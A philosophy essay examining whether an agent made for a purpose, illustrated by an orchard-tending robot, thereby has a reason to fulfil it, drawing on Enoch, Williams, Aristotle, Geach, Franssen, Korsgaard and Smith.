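A defender could drop the comparison with requests and say that every made agent has a standing reason to pursue the purpose it was made for. The workshop's intention would then trigger that reason without a letter, much as the grocer triggers your reason to save money.

Enoch's discussion of his draft helps here. Before he asked, it was already true that if he asked, you would have a reason to read it. This can mean two things, depending on how much of the sentence the words "have a reason" govern. Applied to the robot, the two readings are:

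- *Wide scope*: the robot has a reason to (tend the trees if someone made it to tend them).
- *Narrow scope*: if someone made the robot to tend the trees, it has a reason to tend them.

On the wide reading, the robot has a standing reason, one it has whatever its origin. On the narrow reading, a certain history gives the robot a reason, which is the Intended Purpose Thesis. So the thesis could be true without a standing reason behind it, but we'd want to know why that history gives the robot a reason when other histories don't.

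Enoch takes two possible kinds of explanation from Mark Schroeder's *Cudworth and Normative Explanations* (2005). On the standard model, we explain why you should do one thing by showing that it is a way of doing something else you should do. For example, you should read the draft because that's a way of doing what a colleague asks. On the constitutive model, we explain the fact that you should do something by saying what that fact consists in. Some divine command theorists hold that being under an obligation just is being under a command from God, so they needn't add that we had a prior obligation to obey him. Others do add this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* describes the common view that we have one supreme obligation, to obey God, and that his commands make all our particular obligations follow from it.

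The choice matters because of an argument by the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth. Roughly, a command can't create an obligation unless there is already an obligation to obey it, and no command could have created that prior obligation. Many philosophers have concluded from this that basing all morality on someone's will is incoherent. Schroeder replies that the argument depends on the standard model, and that if it worked, similar arguments would defeat many other moral theories, including ones that don't involve anyone's will. So the basic version isn't incoherent merely because it makes a reason depend on a will.

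The claim that a maker's intention alone can create a reason still needs one of the two explanations, or a third kind that neither Enoch nor Schroeder has been able to think of. Enoch finds the constitutive model far-fetched for requests, because it's hard to believe that having a reason consists in having received a request from him. God's unique place in the universe at least makes the corresponding claim about God intelligible. A robot's makers are in no better position than Enoch. The robot presumably has a reason to get out of a burning shed, and that reason doesn't consist in anything its makers intended.

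That leaves the standing reason. If it exists because robots owe their makers thanks, or because makers have rights over what they make, the thesis is true only in its derivative version. If nothing further explains it, the basic version is true, but the defender has restated the thesis instead of arguing for it. That may be acceptable, since explanations have to stop somewhere, and most people are content to stop at the claim that the fact that an action causes pain is a reason not to do it. But nearly everyone accepts the claim about pain before hearing any theory, and few people would accept the claim about makers that way.

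Some of Enoch's critics think that promises, requests and commands give reasons directly, so he is wrong to look for a standing reason behind every request. If they are right, the defender doesn't need to find a standing reason behind the maker's intention either. But the workshop's intention differs from all of these acts because, on its own, it isn't addressed to anyone.

### Your own intentions and other people's

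Philosophers have argued for decades about whether your *own* intentions can give you reasons. Suppose you have no reason to walk to the next village in the rain, but you decide to do it anyway. If intentions are reasons, you now have a reason to go. You could make any pointless act a bit more reasonable just by deciding on it. Michael Bratman called this bootstrapping. John Broome argues in *Are Intentions Reasons?* that intentions aren't reasons. Bratman was more cautious. He regarded bootstrapping as a difficulty to contain rather than a refutation, as Piller (2013) points out in *The Bootstrapping Objection*.

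Piller thinks the objection fails. He discusses it mainly as Broome applies it to beliefs. Suppose the evidence that carbon dioxide emissions are harmful falls just short of requiring you to believe it. You also believe, on no evidence, that carbon dioxide is poisonous. If that belief were a reason, it could add enough to require you to believe that emissions are harmful, and Broome says it isn't credible that a belief could add to your evidence in this way. Piller answers that this depends on what counts as evidence. If only things you know count, a mere belief adds nothing, but anyone who thinks beliefs are reasons will reject that definition.

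Broome has a second argument, that if beliefs were reasons, every belief would be a reason for itself. Piller replies with a little probability theory. Say that E is a reason to believe H when the probability of H given E is higher than the probability of H alone. Now suppose you become more confident of some claim p, and ask how much support this gives to p itself. The standard rule for updating gives

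P_new(p) = P(p given p) × P_new(p) + P(p given not-p) × P_new(not-p).

The first conditional probability is 1 and the second is 0, so the right-hand side equals P_new(p), the value you started with, and your new confidence never leads to a further increase.

None of this rescues the basic version, but it shows which part of the bootstrapping worry applies to it. The charge of self-support applies only if the same attitude is both the reason and the thing it supports. It doesn't apply here, because the workshop's intention and the robot's pruning belong to different agents. The remaining worry is that reasons would be too easy to create. If the strongest form of the basic version is true, a workshop could give a robot a reason to count gravel just by building it with that intention.

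Philosophers disagree about how much a person's own intentions affect what they have reason to do, and Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* groups them by their answers. Christine Korsgaard and Mark Schroeder think that intending an end gives you a reason to take the means to it. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think an intention makes a difference only when you have sufficient reason for each of several options and conclusive reason for none. Bratman and Broome think both views give intentions too much influence over our reasons, and Brunero offers a new version of the bootstrapping objection against both.

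If even your own intention can't give you a reason, someone else's seems even less likely to. When you intend to reach the village by noon and make no move to leave, something is going wrong in your own mind, which is largely why people suspect that intentions have some authority over us. The robot can ignore the workshop's intention without anything going wrong in its mind. And while you can drop your own intention if it starts to look foolish, the robot can't drop the workshop's, so a bad plan would keep giving the robot a reason for as long as the robot lasted.

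But other people's intentions sometimes bind us where our own don't. Most of us doubt that a promise to yourself can bind you, since you could release yourself whenever you liked. You can't release yourself from a promise to your neighbour. Similarly, if you and another person are each building a sandcastle, you may kick over your own on a whim, but you have a reason not to kick over theirs, partly because they intend to finish it.

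The sandcastle gives some support to the milder version, on which the robot has a reason not to thwart its makers' purpose. It gives little support to the stronger one, because you shouldn't kick her castle but you don't have to carry sand for her. The reason not to interfere with other people's projects also applies to everyone on the beach, just as it gives a passer-by a reason not to sabotage the robot. A defender might object that the robot is the sandcastle, not a passer-by, and that if it walks off there is no project left. That's true, but the robot, unlike sand, can have views about where it would like to be. To say that it must stay because the project is made of it, we'd have to make an assumption about ownership, namely that the workshop is entitled to use the robot as material.

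### Good reasons or a toss of a coin

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask a similar question about the workshop's choice of purpose for the robot. If the workshop had good reasons for its choice, its intention seems to add nothing to them, and the robot should tend the trees because the trees are worth tending. If it had no good reasons, its choice was arbitrary, and it's hard to see how one party's arbitrary choice could give another a reason.

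*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) treats a person's own ends in a way that resembles the first half of this dilemma. It avoids bootstrapping by grounding your reason to take the means in whatever reasons or values support the end. But intention still matters on this view. A week in Lisbon might do you good, but if you don't intend to go, you have no reason to buy a Lisbon guidebook for the trip. Your intention matters because it makes it likely that you'll also take the other steps, such as buying a ticket and packing. The workshop's intention doesn't seem able to play this supporting role, because only the robot's own intention makes it likely that the robot will follow through.

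A maker's good reasons may not be good reasons for the agent it makes. The workshop might have built the robot to pay off the workshop's debts, which is a sensible reason for the workshop, but the robot has no debts. So the first half of the dilemma is too quick to assume that whenever the maker chose well, the agent has the maker's reasons and needs nothing more. A defender may suggest that being made for a purpose is what passes the maker's reasons on to the agent, but this needs explaining as much as the original thesis did. Your employer's reasons for wanting you at work don't become yours merely because she has them, and the usual explanation of how you come to share them involves a contract and a wage.

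The second half has a better-known answer, which is that an arbitrary choice can still give people a reason to act. It makes no difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, but once it has chosen, its drivers have a strong reason to keep to that side. Perhaps a maker's choice among equally good purposes works in the same way. Suppose two orchards, north and south, are equally large and equally neglected, and the robot can look after only one. The workshop tossed a coin and made the robot for the north one. It seems the robot now has a reason to go north.

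Driving on the left matters because other drivers do it. If the workshop has also built a second robot for the south orchard, the first should go north, since otherwise one orchard will get two gardeners and the other none. But it should go north however the work came to be divided. To isolate the maker's intention, suppose there is no second robot and nobody has made plans that depend on where this one goes. The case for going north is then much weaker, and many people will say the robot may go to either orchard.

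Someone who still feels a slight pull towards the north can test it by adding one dying sapling to the south orchard. If the workshop's intention has some weight, it might outweigh one sapling. If it only breaks ties, the robot should go south, because the options are no longer tied. Scanlon and Chang's tie-breaking view is about one's own intentions, where it has an obvious attraction because a person who can't choose between two good things may dither and get neither. The robot can avoid dithering by tossing its own coin. It could use the workshop's toss to save itself the trouble, but that wouldn't make the chosen orchard the better option.

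The dilemma is a less serious problem for the Intended Purpose Thesis than for divine command theory. If God's commands alone make things obligatory, God could have made cruelty obligatory, and most believers find that unacceptable. The thesis implies only that an agent made for cruelty would have *some* reason to be cruel, which other reasons would easily outweigh. How bad that implication is depends on what we think about wicked makers.

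### The duplicate and the poisoner

The lightning-made duplicate counts against the basic version only if it has exactly the same reasons as the original robot. The critic can't establish this just by showing that the two are alike in themselves and in their surroundings, because agents alike in those ways can have different reasons if their histories differ. Suppose you borrow fifty pounds from a friend, and that night lightning makes a duplicate of you. You owe your friend the money, but the duplicate doesn't, although it seems to remember borrowing it and may well offer to pay. Nor is the duplicate bound by your promises, since it never made them. The critic can't rule out in advance that being made for a purpose is also a part of an agent's history that gives it a reason.

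The critic can point to a difference, however. You took the money, and you gave your word. The robot did nothing to bring its history about, and by the time it could do anything the workshop's part was over. Are there reasons that come from a history in which the agent took no part? Perhaps children have some towards their parents, or citizens towards the country they were born in. These are contested, and the people who believe in them usually appeal to benefits received or to legitimate authority. Nobody I can think of who defends them — 

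and they have able defenders — rests the case simply on somebody's having had a plan for the child or the citizen.

If a maker's intention is a reason, then a robot built to poison an orchard has some reason to poison it. Critics find this absurd and conclude that such intentions aren't reasons.

A defender can accept that the robot has a reason to poison the trees and explain why this sounds absurd. The reason would be tiny, the reasons against it are enormous, and we often say there's "no reason" to do something when we mean no reason worth mentioning. People do talk this way, but an outweighed reason usually still matters in some way. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you had to take a stranger to hospital, you did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation. The robot doesn't seem to owe the poisoner an explanation for leaving the trees alone.

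The defender may do better to say that the wickedness of the purpose is a disabler, which stops the intention from being a reason at all. Many people think that a hired killer's promise to his client gives him no reason to commit the murder, without concluding that a promise to feed a cat gives no reason either. Similarly, a poisoner's intention might give no reason while a decent workshop's does. The parallel is sound up to a point, but we believe that wickedness disables the killer's promise because we were already sure that ordinary promises give reasons, whereas it is still in dispute whether ordinary makers' intentions do.

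### Kagan's additive fallacy

All these arguments compare two cases that differ in one respect to test whether that difference matters. Moral philosophers often use this method. In James Rachels's famous pair of cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

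Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to drawing the general conclusion from the pair. The inference assumes that each morally relevant factor contributes separately, and that the verdict on an act is the sum of these contributions. If so, a factor that made no difference in one pair would make none anywhere. But factors may combine in other ways. One might multiply the effect of another, or matter only when another is present. Killing might then be worse than letting die in most cases, but no worse in Smith's and Jones's.

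We can illustrate this for the robot with made-up numbers. A positive number measures how strongly the considerations favour carrying out the purpose, and a negative one how strongly they count against it. Under one rule, the maker's intention always adds 2, while under another it strengthens whatever is already there by a fifth.

| Purpose | Without the intention | Intention adds 2 | Intention strengthens by a fifth |
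|---|---|---|---|
| Tending healthy trees | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Tending dead trees | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Poisoning the trees | −10 | −8 | −12 |

The rules agree about healthy trees but disagree about dead ones, where the second rule gives the intention no weight. So if you're sure the robot has no reason to water dead trees, you have evidence against the first rule but not the second. The second rule can't be quite right either, since in the last row it makes a malicious intention count against the malicious act. A defender would want a rule on which an intention strengthens the case for good purposes and has no effect on the case for bad ones. Such a rule is easy to state, but it's hard to find a reason to believe it.

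Kagan's point also limits what the defender can conclude. Even if the robot with healthy trees and a kindly workshop had slightly more reason to prune than its duplicate, it wouldn't follow that every maker's intention has the same effect.

Paired cases can still be useful if they cover the conditions under which someone claims that the intention matters. The best test of the basic version is probably the case most favourable to it, with healthy trees, a decent workshop, and both the original and the duplicate present. We also have to suppose, with some effort, that nobody at the workshop will be disappointed and that the original owes it no gratitude. If the original still seems to have more reason to prune, that is some evidence for the basic version. If it doesn't, a defender can always propose a further condition that the case fails to meet. This is consistent with Kagan's warning, but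 each new condition narrows the claim and gives us less reason to care whether it's true.

### What the robot cares about

Bernard Williams would have asked what the robot already cares about. In "Internal and External Reasons", he argued that you have a reason to do something only if you could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives you have now. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. Deliberation can also change these motives. You might notice that another way of spending the evening would suit you better, or imagine something vividly and discover that you don't want it after all.

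One of Williams's examples resembles the orchard case. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army as a matter of family pride, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family may say that there is a reason for him to enlist, even when they know that no motive of his would ever lead him to do so. Williams thought that this claim is then false, or at best a way of bullying him. A family's expectations of a son are not quite the same as a maker's intention, but they are similar enough to show how Williams's view applies.

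If no amount of clear thinking would lead the robot that likes geometry and is indifferent to trees from its present concerns to an interest in pruning, then on Williams's view it has no reason to prune, whatever the workshop intended. If it had an implanted desire to see trees flourish, it would have a reason to prune, and so would the lightning-made duplicate, which would have the same desire but no maker. The workshop's intention would explain how the original came by its desire, but it would not justify pruning for either robot.

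The makers' intention could still give the robot a reason, but only if the workshop had built it to care about doing what its makers wanted. The robot could then get from its loyalty and the fact that they wanted the trees tended to a motive for pruning. But if the workshop had made it loyal to strangers, it would equally have a reason to do what a stranger wanted.

The thesis can more easily meet requirements weaker than Williams's. Rossi (2021), in *Elusive Reasons and the Motivational Constraint*, discusses the claim that a consideration can be a reason for you only if it's logically possible for it to move you. Various forms of internalism, the family of views that includes Williams's, entail this claim, but one can accept it without accepting them. The robot easily meets this requirement, since there is no contradiction in its pruning a tree because the workshop made it to prune.

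Some purposes might fail even this test. Suppose parents conceive a second child so that she'll love her brother for his own sake and never because they planned it. If she loved him because they had made her to, she would defeat the plan. Robertson's *Reasons and Practical Possibility* describes a similar dispute over whether you can have a reason that you couldn't act for. Those who say you can't will deny that the parents' intention gives the girl a reason, since she can't carry out the plan because it is their plan. Those who say you can will think this objection confuses what she has reason to do with what should be on her mind while she does it.

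Externalists reject Williams's view. They think some reasons apply to people whatever they care about, and their usual examples are moral. A man who treats his wife brutally has a reason to stop, even if nothing in his present character would lead him to see it. In the doctoral thesis *Externalism or Bust*, Stuart (2021) argues that internalism wrongly restricts which reasons can exist and can't accommodate moral reasons at all. If externalists are right, the geometry-loving robot may have a reason to prune despite its indifference to trees.

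But externalism only allows for reasons that don't depend on the agent's motives; it doesn't determine which facts are such reasons. The brutal husband's reason to stop comes from what he is doing to his wife, and anyone who doubted it could look at how she is affected. If someone asks why the geometry-loving robot has a reason to prune, the defender of the basic version can show them the drawings, but they may still reasonably ask why the robot should follow them.

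## From working well to having a reason

Perhaps the robot should follow the drawings because doing so makes it a good orchard robot. A knife that won't cut is a bad knife, and an orchard robot that proves theorems instead of pruning is presumably a bad orchard robot. The workshop's intention settled what the robot is for, which settles what counts as its working well. If there is always some reason to work well rather than badly, the robot has a reason to prune.

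This version of the thesis, which long predates robots, is derivative because the intention matters only through the function it gives the robot.

### Aristotle's function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what the highest human good is. Nearly everyone agrees to call it happiness, but he thinks this is a platitude until someone explains what happiness is. To explain it, he looks for the function of a human being.

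1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function, as a flute-player's lies in playing the flute.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be odd if a human being had none.
3. The human function must be peculiar to humans. This excludes nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. What remains is an active life of the part of us that has reason.
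4. A good such-and-such has the same function as any other, but performs it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good one plays it well.
5. Performing a function well means performing it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
6. So the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue, and it takes a complete life, since one fine day doesn't make anyone happy.

The second step looks weak. A carpenter has a function because he took up carpentry, and he can give it up. An eye has one because of what it does for the rest of the animal. Neither example is a reason to think that a whole human being is for anything. The argument is more plausible if "function" just means the characteristic activity of a kind of thing, but then it has nothing to do with a maker's purpose. The third step is also open to challenge, because humans do many things that no other animal does, such as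 cooking, and nobody thinks the good life consists mainly in cooking.

Another objection is that the argument confuses being a good human with what is good *for* a human. A superb lyre-player, for example, may hate the lyre. Aristotle has a reply, because he has already argued that we choose happiness for its own sake and never for the sake of anything else, and he identifies happiness with living well. But no one has given a similar argument about the orchard robot, whose excellence is good for the apples and the workshop's accounts but may not be good for the robot.

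Aristotle also doesn't tell us to do something *because* it is our function. We already want happiness, and he appeals to our function only to find out what happiness is. Someone who says the robot should prune because that is its function leaves out the part of the argument that explains why anyone would care.

Aristotle observed that some ends are worth pursuing because of higher ones. People make bridles for the sake of riding, and they ride to war for the sake of victory. The people at the workshop have a similar series of ends. They want the trees pruned to get apples, the apples to make money, and the money for whatever makes them happy. This explains why they want the pruning done, but the series ends in their happiness, not the robot's.

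To apply the argument to the robot, we would have to decide what kind of thing it is. Its function as an orchard robot is to tend trees, but its function as a reasoning being is to reason well, which it could do by proving theorems. Aristotle eventually ranked contemplation above every other activity, so he might have advised the robot to prove theorems rather than tend trees.

### Good, and good as a such-and-such

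In *Good and Evil*, Geach helps explain why it matters what kind of thing we take the robot to be. A red car is a car and it is red, and you can find out these two things separately. You might see from a distance that something is red, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. "Big" doesn't work like this. If a big flea were a flea and also big, it would be a big animal, since a flea is an animal. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive.

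He argues that "good" is always attributive, meaning that nothing is just good; it has to be a good something. You couldn't discover that something was a good car by observing that it was good and having a friend observe that it was a car. The noun supplies the standard, often by indicating what the thing is for. You don't really know what a good hygrometer is until you know that hygrometers are for measuring humidity.

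So a defender of the route from function is right that purposes bring standards that don't depend on anyone's taste. But Geach points out that he can call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him. That description would help a commando leader choose burglars for a special job, but it wouldn't influence people who don't want a burglar. In general, calling something a good A influences your choice only if you want an A. The workshop wanted an orchard robot, so it cared what makes one good. The robot wasn't looking for one, so it can accept everything the workshop says about good orchard robots without this affecting its choices.

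Geach sees that morality faces the same difficulty. If adultery is a bad human act, why should that deter someone who is about to commit it? Geach thinks this is a reasonable question, and that the only relevant answer appeals to something the questioner wants. His own answer is that calling a way of acting good or bad bears on a choice everyone has to make, whereas people can avoid choosing a knife or a horse.

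Even if this works for good human acts, it doesn't work for more specialised acts. A tennis stroke is a human act, but as Geach says, a good tennis stroke needn't be a good human act, and calling it good doesn't appeal to something every agent must want. Pruning is like tennis, because the robot has to act in some way but doesn't have to act as an orchard robot.

Pigden argues in *Identifying Goodness* that "good" has a predicative use as well as an attributive one. We seem able to call a thumbscrew a bad thing without meaning that it is a poor thumbscrew. If Pigden is right, someone could say that tending an orchard is simply good, and that this gives the robot a reason to do it. But a passer-by with a bucket would have the same reason, so it wouldn't depend on the robot's having been made for the job.

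### What a watch ought to do

We call artefacts good or bad, and we also say that a watch ought to keep time. If this is the same "ought" that we apply to people, then artefacts are subject to norms because of what they are for, and made agents might be too.

Raz restricts norms to human agents, so a norm can't give a watch a reason to do anything. On his account, as *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* describes it, a norm has four parts: an "ought", the people to whom it applies, the act it requires of them, and the circumstances in which it requires it. A norm gives those people a reason to do the act and a reason not to act on certain competing reasons. A soldier ordered to stay at his post has a reason to stay, and he isn't supposed to weigh this against the comfort of his bed. Dancy's view leads to the same result for a watch. He thinks that "a knife ought to be sharp"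 isn't normative unless it favours some action, such as an engineer's making sharp knives.

Krist Vaesen, who wrote the article, thinks both philosophers are missing something. Treating the "ought" as an expectation doesn't explain it away. If you drop a pen, you expect it to fall, but you wouldn't call it a bad pen if it hung in the air. You would call it a bad pen if it didn't write, because people make pens to write with. The expectation and the "ought" can even conflict. Suppose you left your car's headlights on and they are now very dim. You think the car ought to start, because that is what cars are for, but you fully expect that it won't.

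Another way to explain away the "ought" is to treat it as a claim about what the designer should have done. This fits a new car that explodes when you turn the key, because somebody did a bad job. But a very old car can fail to start without anybody having done anything wrong, since no designer has ever produced a car that lasts forever. Vaesen concludes that some norms apply to the artefact itself. He takes these norms to be hypothetical, so that if a machine is to count as an adder, it ought to produce eleven when given seven and four. He understands what people ought to do in a parallel way. If someone is to count as rational, she ought to act in certain ways given her beliefs and desires.

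Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, agrees with Raz that only people act for reasons, but still finds a place for artefacts among normative matters. The reasons belong to their users. Letting K stand for a kind of artefact and K-ing for its use, the proposal is roughly this:

- *x is a good K*: because of x's features, anyone who wants the result of K-ing has a reason to use x for K-ing.
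- *x is a malfunctioning K*: because of x's features, people have a reason not to use x for K-ing.

So a good drill gives you a reason to use it if you want a hole. The reason also depends on your abilities and circumstances. A good car gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive herself to school, and an electric drill isn't much use in a field without power. A malfunction is a reason only against using a thing for its own function. If your electric iron burns out, you shouldn't press shirts with it, but it will make a better paperweight than before because you'll never need to take it off your papers to iron a shirt.

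Franssen thinks that "the watch ought to keep time", taken literally, is a category mistake. The speaker means that she is justified in expecting it to keep time. She may have evidence, because people have tested watches of this type, or she may be entitled to expect it because the maker or the shop promised that it would work. Entitlement helps explain the car with a flat battery, because you can be entitled to something that you don't expect to get. The very old car is harder to explain, since its owner may have neither the evidence nor the promise. Franssen could say that we just mean the car is malfunctioning, and therefore that people who need to get somewhere should use something else.

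Other writers also think an artefact's function is relevant to how people should use it. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, adapts Raz's idea of reasons that exclude other reasons, and argues that proper functions provide "institutional reasons" for use. These are reasons for the user, not for the artefact. Perhaps they explain why you shouldn't prop a door open with a fire extinguisher, even though it would work very well.

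Whether Vaesen or Franssen has the better account of "ought" matters little for the case of the orchard robot. Vaesen holds that norms can apply to a watch, but he doesn't claim that the watch has reasons, and he says it is of minor importance whether these norms are "genuinely normative". His adder ought to produce eleven *if it is to count as an adder*, but nothing in his theory implies that the machine has a reason to care about being one.

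### The missing step

Unlike a watch, a made agent can act for reasons, so it isn't a category mistake to say that it ought to do something. This may be why it is tempting to infer a reason from a function. Nobody is likely to confuse a watch, which has a function, with the people who have reasons, but the robot has a function and can also have reasons. That makes the claim that the robot ought to prune intelligible, but it doesn't make the claim true.

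Here is the inference again:

1. This is an orchard robot.
2. A good orchard robot tends the orchard.
3. So this robot has a reason to tend the orchard.

The premises support only the weaker conclusion that the robot must tend the orchard *if it is to be a good orchard robot*. To get to the third line, we have to add that the robot has a reason to be a good orchard robot, which is more or less what we wanted to prove.

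Belonging to a kind doesn't always give a thing a reason to be a good member of it. Good burglars don't wake the household, but being a burglar doesn't give someone a reason to improve his technique, though he may have one if he wants to stay out of prison. The robot also belongs to many kinds at once. It is a geometer, and good geometers finish their proofs. It is heavy enough to be a doorstop, and good doorstops stay where they are. If it had a reason to be good at everything it could count as, it would have a reason to stand in a doorway permanently.

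A defender will say that "orchard robot" is special because it's the kind the workshop meant to make. That does pick out one kind. But if we ask why this kind should give the robot a reason when the others don't, the answer is that the workshop made the robot to be one, which takes us back to the original thesis. Appealing to function explains what would count as success for the robot, but not why it should try to succeed.

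On Franssen's formula, if the robot is a good one, anyone who wants an orchard tended has a reason to use it. That includes the workshop, and it would include a robot that loved trees, which could use its own pruning arm. It would not include a robot that cares only for geometry.

We can test the missing step on a well-made thumbscrew. It turns smoothly, doesn't slip and causes a great deal of pain. It is clearly a good thumbscrew, and our horror at what it does is no reason to call it a poor one. As Franssen says of a similar case, the judgment that you shouldn't kill your neighbour has nothing to do with the quality of the knife. Franssen says artefacts can be morally good too, and mentions public litter baskets, but being morally good is different from working well.

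The formula implies that a man who wants to crush someone's thumbs has a reason to use the thumbscrew. Franssen would call this a reason on rational rather than moral grounds. If that still seems to concede too much, we can give the "if" the wide scope we considered for the robot. The man then has a reason to (use an effective instrument if he is going to torture), and he can comply with it just as well by giving up torture.

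Suppose somebody builds a torture machine that can act for reasons, and that it too is excellently made. Does it have a reason to torture people because that is what a good machine of its kind would do? As with the robot built to poison trees, a defender could say that wickedness disables the reason or that other reasons outweigh it. If wickedness disables the reason, then a standard for being good of one's kind isn't enough to provide a reason, since that standard still applies to the machine. If other reasons outweigh it, then the machine still has some reason to cause more pain rather than less, which I doubt many people who liked the argument about good orchard robots had in mind.

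### Agency as a function

The burglar can stop being a burglar, and the robot can leave the orchard. But we may belong to one kind, *agent*, that we can't leave so easily. If agents have a function, or something like one, perhaps its standards apply to all of us whether we like them or not.

This is the hope behind constitutivism. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes it as a family of attempts to ground normativity in the norms, standards, motives or aims that are constitutive of action and agency. A standard is constitutive of an activity if you have to be subject to it to count as engaging in the activity. Christine Korsgaard, whose work did most to make the view popular, compares acting with building a house. Houses are for shelter, so someone building one can't sensibly ask why it should keep out the rain. If she doesn't care whether it does, it's not clear that she is building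 a house rather than piling up bricks. Korsgaard thinks the point of acting is to make yourself the author of what you do, rather than a place where impulses compete. She argues that you can do this only by governing yourself by principles, and that these include the principles of morality.

Michael Smith (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. He borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea of a "goodness-fixing kind", a kind that supplies a standard for ranking its own members. *Parasite* is one such kind, because parasites live off hosts and we can rank them by how successfully they do it. Smith says that *agent* is another. Agents have desires, form beliefs about how to satisfy them, and act on the two together, and some agents do this better than others.

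At the top of the ranking are ideal agents, who reliably do what they have most reason to do. To work out what they would have to be like, Smith starts from a view associated with David Hume, on which an ideal agent can have any coherent set of desires as long as she knows how to satisfy them. Smith thinks such an agent falls short of the ideal because her success depends on luck. What she wants today may ruin her chances of doing what she has reason to do next year, and other agents may get in her way.

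So Smith adds two desires that every ideal agent must have. The first is that all agents have the capacities to find out how to get what they want and to get it. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, unless that person is interfering with someone else. He also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so each is much less likely to be thwarted by her earlier self or her neighbours. What an ordinary agent has reason to do depends on what her ideal counterpart would want her to do in her actual circumstances. If this is right, every agent who can have reasons has some reason to help others and leave them in peace, whatever she cares about.

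This ambitious argument replaces the one in Smith's earlier book, *The Moral Problem*, where he hoped that perfect reasoners would all come to want the same things. He now thinks he gave no adequate grounds for that hope. Two excellent philosophers could each make their moral beliefs as coherent as possible, and one could end up a utilitarian while the other accepted a rival theory. The new argument avoids this problem by starting from the nature of agency rather than from anybody's moral beliefs. A critic might still question the demand for robust success. Wanting very little would make success more robust, but few people think that an agent who wants only to sit in the shade is closer to perfection for that reason.

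In his comparison with parasites, Smith doesn't suggest that a tapeworm has any reason to be a good tapeworm. It lacks the concepts he thinks a being needs to have normative reasons, and even a tapeworm that had them could wonder why it should go on living off its host. So agents don't get their reasons from belonging to a kind with a built-in standard. On Smith's view, the kind *agent* matters because what we have reason to do is tied to what ideal agents would want, and reasons have no similar connection to ideal orchard robots.

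### Agents and shmagents

The best-known objection to constitutivism comes from Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*. Suppose Korsgaard is right that every agent must have a certain aim. Now imagine a "shmagent", a being as much like an agent as possible but without that aim. If you tell it that it is failing by the standards of agency, it can reply that it is happy being a shmagent. To answer it, you would need to show that there is a reason to be an agent, and deriving that reason from the standards of agency would be circular.

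For example, you aren't really playing chess if you move your bishop like a knight, but that fact won't persuade anyone to play. If you have no reason to play chess, the rules give you no reason to move your bishop diagonally.

Constitutivists usually reply that we can't opt out of agency as we can opt out of chess. You can give up chess for draughts, but you make that switch as an agent. Even if you ask "Why should I be an agent?", you are asking for reasons, and to ask for reasons and be ready to act on the answer is already to exercise agency. Smith's argument begins in a similar way. Someone who wonders whether she can know anything just by thinking about it wants to find out, and is trying to by attending to the question. So she is an agent, and she can know that she is. Geach used the same sort of reasoning fifty years before Enoch's article, when he said that nobody can avoid choosing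 how to act.

This may show that the shmagent can't ask its question, but it doesn't obviously show that the standards of agency deserve our respect. If your captors make you play chess every day, you can't avoid the game, but you may still have no reason to care about playing well. Constitutivists will answer that the captive can consider the game from outside and ask what it is worth, whereas nobody can ask for reasons from outside agency. I find this answer better than it first sounds, though it establishes more about where questions can be asked than about what the right answers are.

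Another reply doesn't depend on whether we can escape agency. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could ground reasons for agents to act even if there were no further reason to be an agent. This seems logically right. Being in pain can give you a reason to take an aspirin, even if you have no reason to be a creature that feels pain. But constitutivists still have to show that agency does ground reasons in this way.

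Suppose they can. The orchard robot then has whatever reasons all agents have, as do a human being and the duplicate that lightning produced in the scrapyard. None of the three has these reasons because of what someone made it for. And the reply that answered Enoch's objection about agency doesn't work for the kind *orchard robot*, because the robot can ask why it should be an orchard robot, decide that it shouldn't, and walk away, exercising its agency throughout.

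If the workshop built a robot that could only tend trees, it would limit the robot's options without giving it a reason to tend them, just as locking a cell doesn't give the prisoner a reason to be there. Korsgaard's view is more promising. She thinks we also get reasons from our practical identities, the descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as being someone's friend or a teacher. A robot that came to value itself as the keeper of this orchard might have reasons that no passer-by has. But it would have them because it had endorsed that identity, which the duplicate could endorse too. At most, the workshop's intention would have led the robot to consider that identity.

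The standards of agency may even count against the purpose. Suppose the robot was designed to spray the trees every spring, and it discovers that the spray is getting into a neighbour's well. By the workshop's standard, a good orchard robot goes on spraying. On Korsgaard's view, the robot has to decide for itself whether this is a principle it can act on, and if it sprays merely because that's what it is for, it hasn't made the decision an agent should make. On Smith's view, the robot's ideal counterpart would want it not to interfere with the neighbour. The counterpart would also want it not to interfere with the workshop, so it might well advise against cutting the trees down for fun. But it would give the same advice to a trespasser with an axe, and it would advise the workshop not to interfere with the robot.

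A good agent can still accept what its makers had in mind. The robot could examine the plan, judge it sensible and do the pruning. The workshop could even have made it to exercise good judgment, in which case it couldn't be a good agent without fulfilling its purpose. But even without that purpose, it would have the same reason to judge well as any other agent.

### Plantinga's design plan and Swampman

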